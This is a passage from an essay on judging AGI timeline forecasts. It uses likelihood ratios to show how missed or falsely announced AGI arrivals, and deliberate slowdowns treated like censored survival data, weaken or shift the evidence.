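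With p_short at 50%, p_long at 1.5% and u at 30%, the ratio is 0.99/0.65. It falls from 2.0 to 1.5 because "no AGI" now includes some cases in which the short forecaster was right.

| Chance that an arrival goes unrecognised | 35% for 2027 | 50% for 2027 | 65% for 2027 | 95% by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 19 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
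| 50% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Doubt about whether we would recognize AGI most weakens the evidence that would otherwise be strongest. If u is the chance of missing AGI's arrival, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/u. A 30% chance of missing it therefore limits the ratio to 3.3:1, even against someone who was certain that AGI would come. Amodei's deadline passing without apparent AGI is strong evidence against his forecast only if we are very sure we would have noticed AGI.

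An AI that reached the AGI threshold in December 2027 might go unnoticed that month, but probably not for two more years. A judge could therefore wait until the end of 2028 to score 2027, using everything that had come out by then. Employees of AI companies could judge the automation of AI research sooner than outsiders, since they would see it firsthand.

People can also make the opposite mistake and announce AGI too early. In February 2026, a piece in *Nature* argued that the leading AI systems already counted as AGI. Most LEAP panelists evidently disagreed under their own definition, since their median forecast two months later was 2050. Anyone who accepts the argument thinks AGI arrived before either group made its forecast, so for them 2027 can't provide evidence about when it will arrive.

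False announcements can greatly weaken the evidence from an apparent arrival, though they hardly affect the evidence from a year in which no AGI is seen. Suppose the judge has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that AGI has arrived in a year without it, and still misses 30% of real arrivals. If the judge sees no AGI, the ratio in the panel's favour stays at about 1.5:1. If the judge thinks AGI has arrived, the ratio in favour of a 50% forecast is only 3.7:1, compared with 33:1 without false announcements. If the panel is right, most apparent arrivals in 2027 would be mistakes.

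Both problems are smaller if the forecasters agree beforehand on a definition and on who will apply it. LEAP does this by letting its own members decide. That gives the question a clear answer, but members are then predicting their colleagues' opinions as well as AI's abilities.

### If companies or governments slow AI down

The AI Futures Project's SAR forecast is conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the condition presumably extends to TED-AI, which the group expects to follow from SAR. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, contrasts an ordinary forecast of whether the Democrats will win an election with a conditional forecast of how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody finds out whether the conditional forecast was right.

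The AI Futures Project's forecast applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development. If governments halted development in January 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher (SAR) appeared that year, the forecast would be untested. An accidental slowdown, such as one caused by a chip shortage, wouldn't excuse a failed forecast. It is less clear how large a deliberate slowdown must be to count as "substantial". A year-long pause across the industry would count, but a few weeks' pause at one company probably wouldn't.

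A conditional forecast can give an event a higher probability than the forecaster gives it overall. Suppose someone gives SAR a 60% chance in 2027 without a slowdown and 20% with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance. Their overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. The panel's question didn't assume there would be no slowdown, so the panel's 1.5% already allows for one. Its probability given no slowdown should be slightly higher, though as before this barely changes the ratio.

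If a slowdown begins partway through the year, the earlier months still count as evidence. Survival analysts have a standard way to handle this, because patients often leave medical studies early. The researchers know only that such a patient was alive when last seen, so they call the record *censored* and use the probability of surviving at least until that date.

A judge can treat AGI in the same way. Suppose a slowdown starts on 1 July 2027 and a forecaster had given TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving that year. With a constant hazard, that forecast implies a 71% chance that TED-AI doesn't arrive in the first six months. The panel's forecast implies just over 99%, so the ratio is 1.4:1 instead of the 2:1 for the full year. If the forecaster had put only 10% on the first half of the year, because TED-AI would probably come some time after SAR, the ratio would be 1.1:1 and the judge would learn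 almost nothing.

The standard method works only if the reason for the censoring is unrelated to how close the event was. A medical study, for example, would give misleading results if patients tended to leave because they were getting sicker. Similarly, companies and governments are more likely to slow AI development if AI looks close to dangerous. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause because they expect SAR in 2027, and Mowshowitz notes that pausing or pacing development would lengthen timelines.

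A slowdown could therefore be evidence for short timelines. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 30% if the AI Futures Project is right about how close SAR is, and 10% if the panel is right. A slowdown would then favour the AI Futures Project by 3:1. Six months without TED-AI would favour the panel by 1.4:1, so together they would favour the AI Futures Project by 2.1:1. Someone who started at 50:50 would be 68% confident in the AI Futures Project's forecast after a year in which AGI didn't arrive.

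These two percentages are invented, and the real ones would be hard to estimate. Governments might also slow AI down because they believed the forecasts. A slowdown for that reason would be evidence that the AI Futures Project was persuasive, but much weaker evidence that SAR was close.
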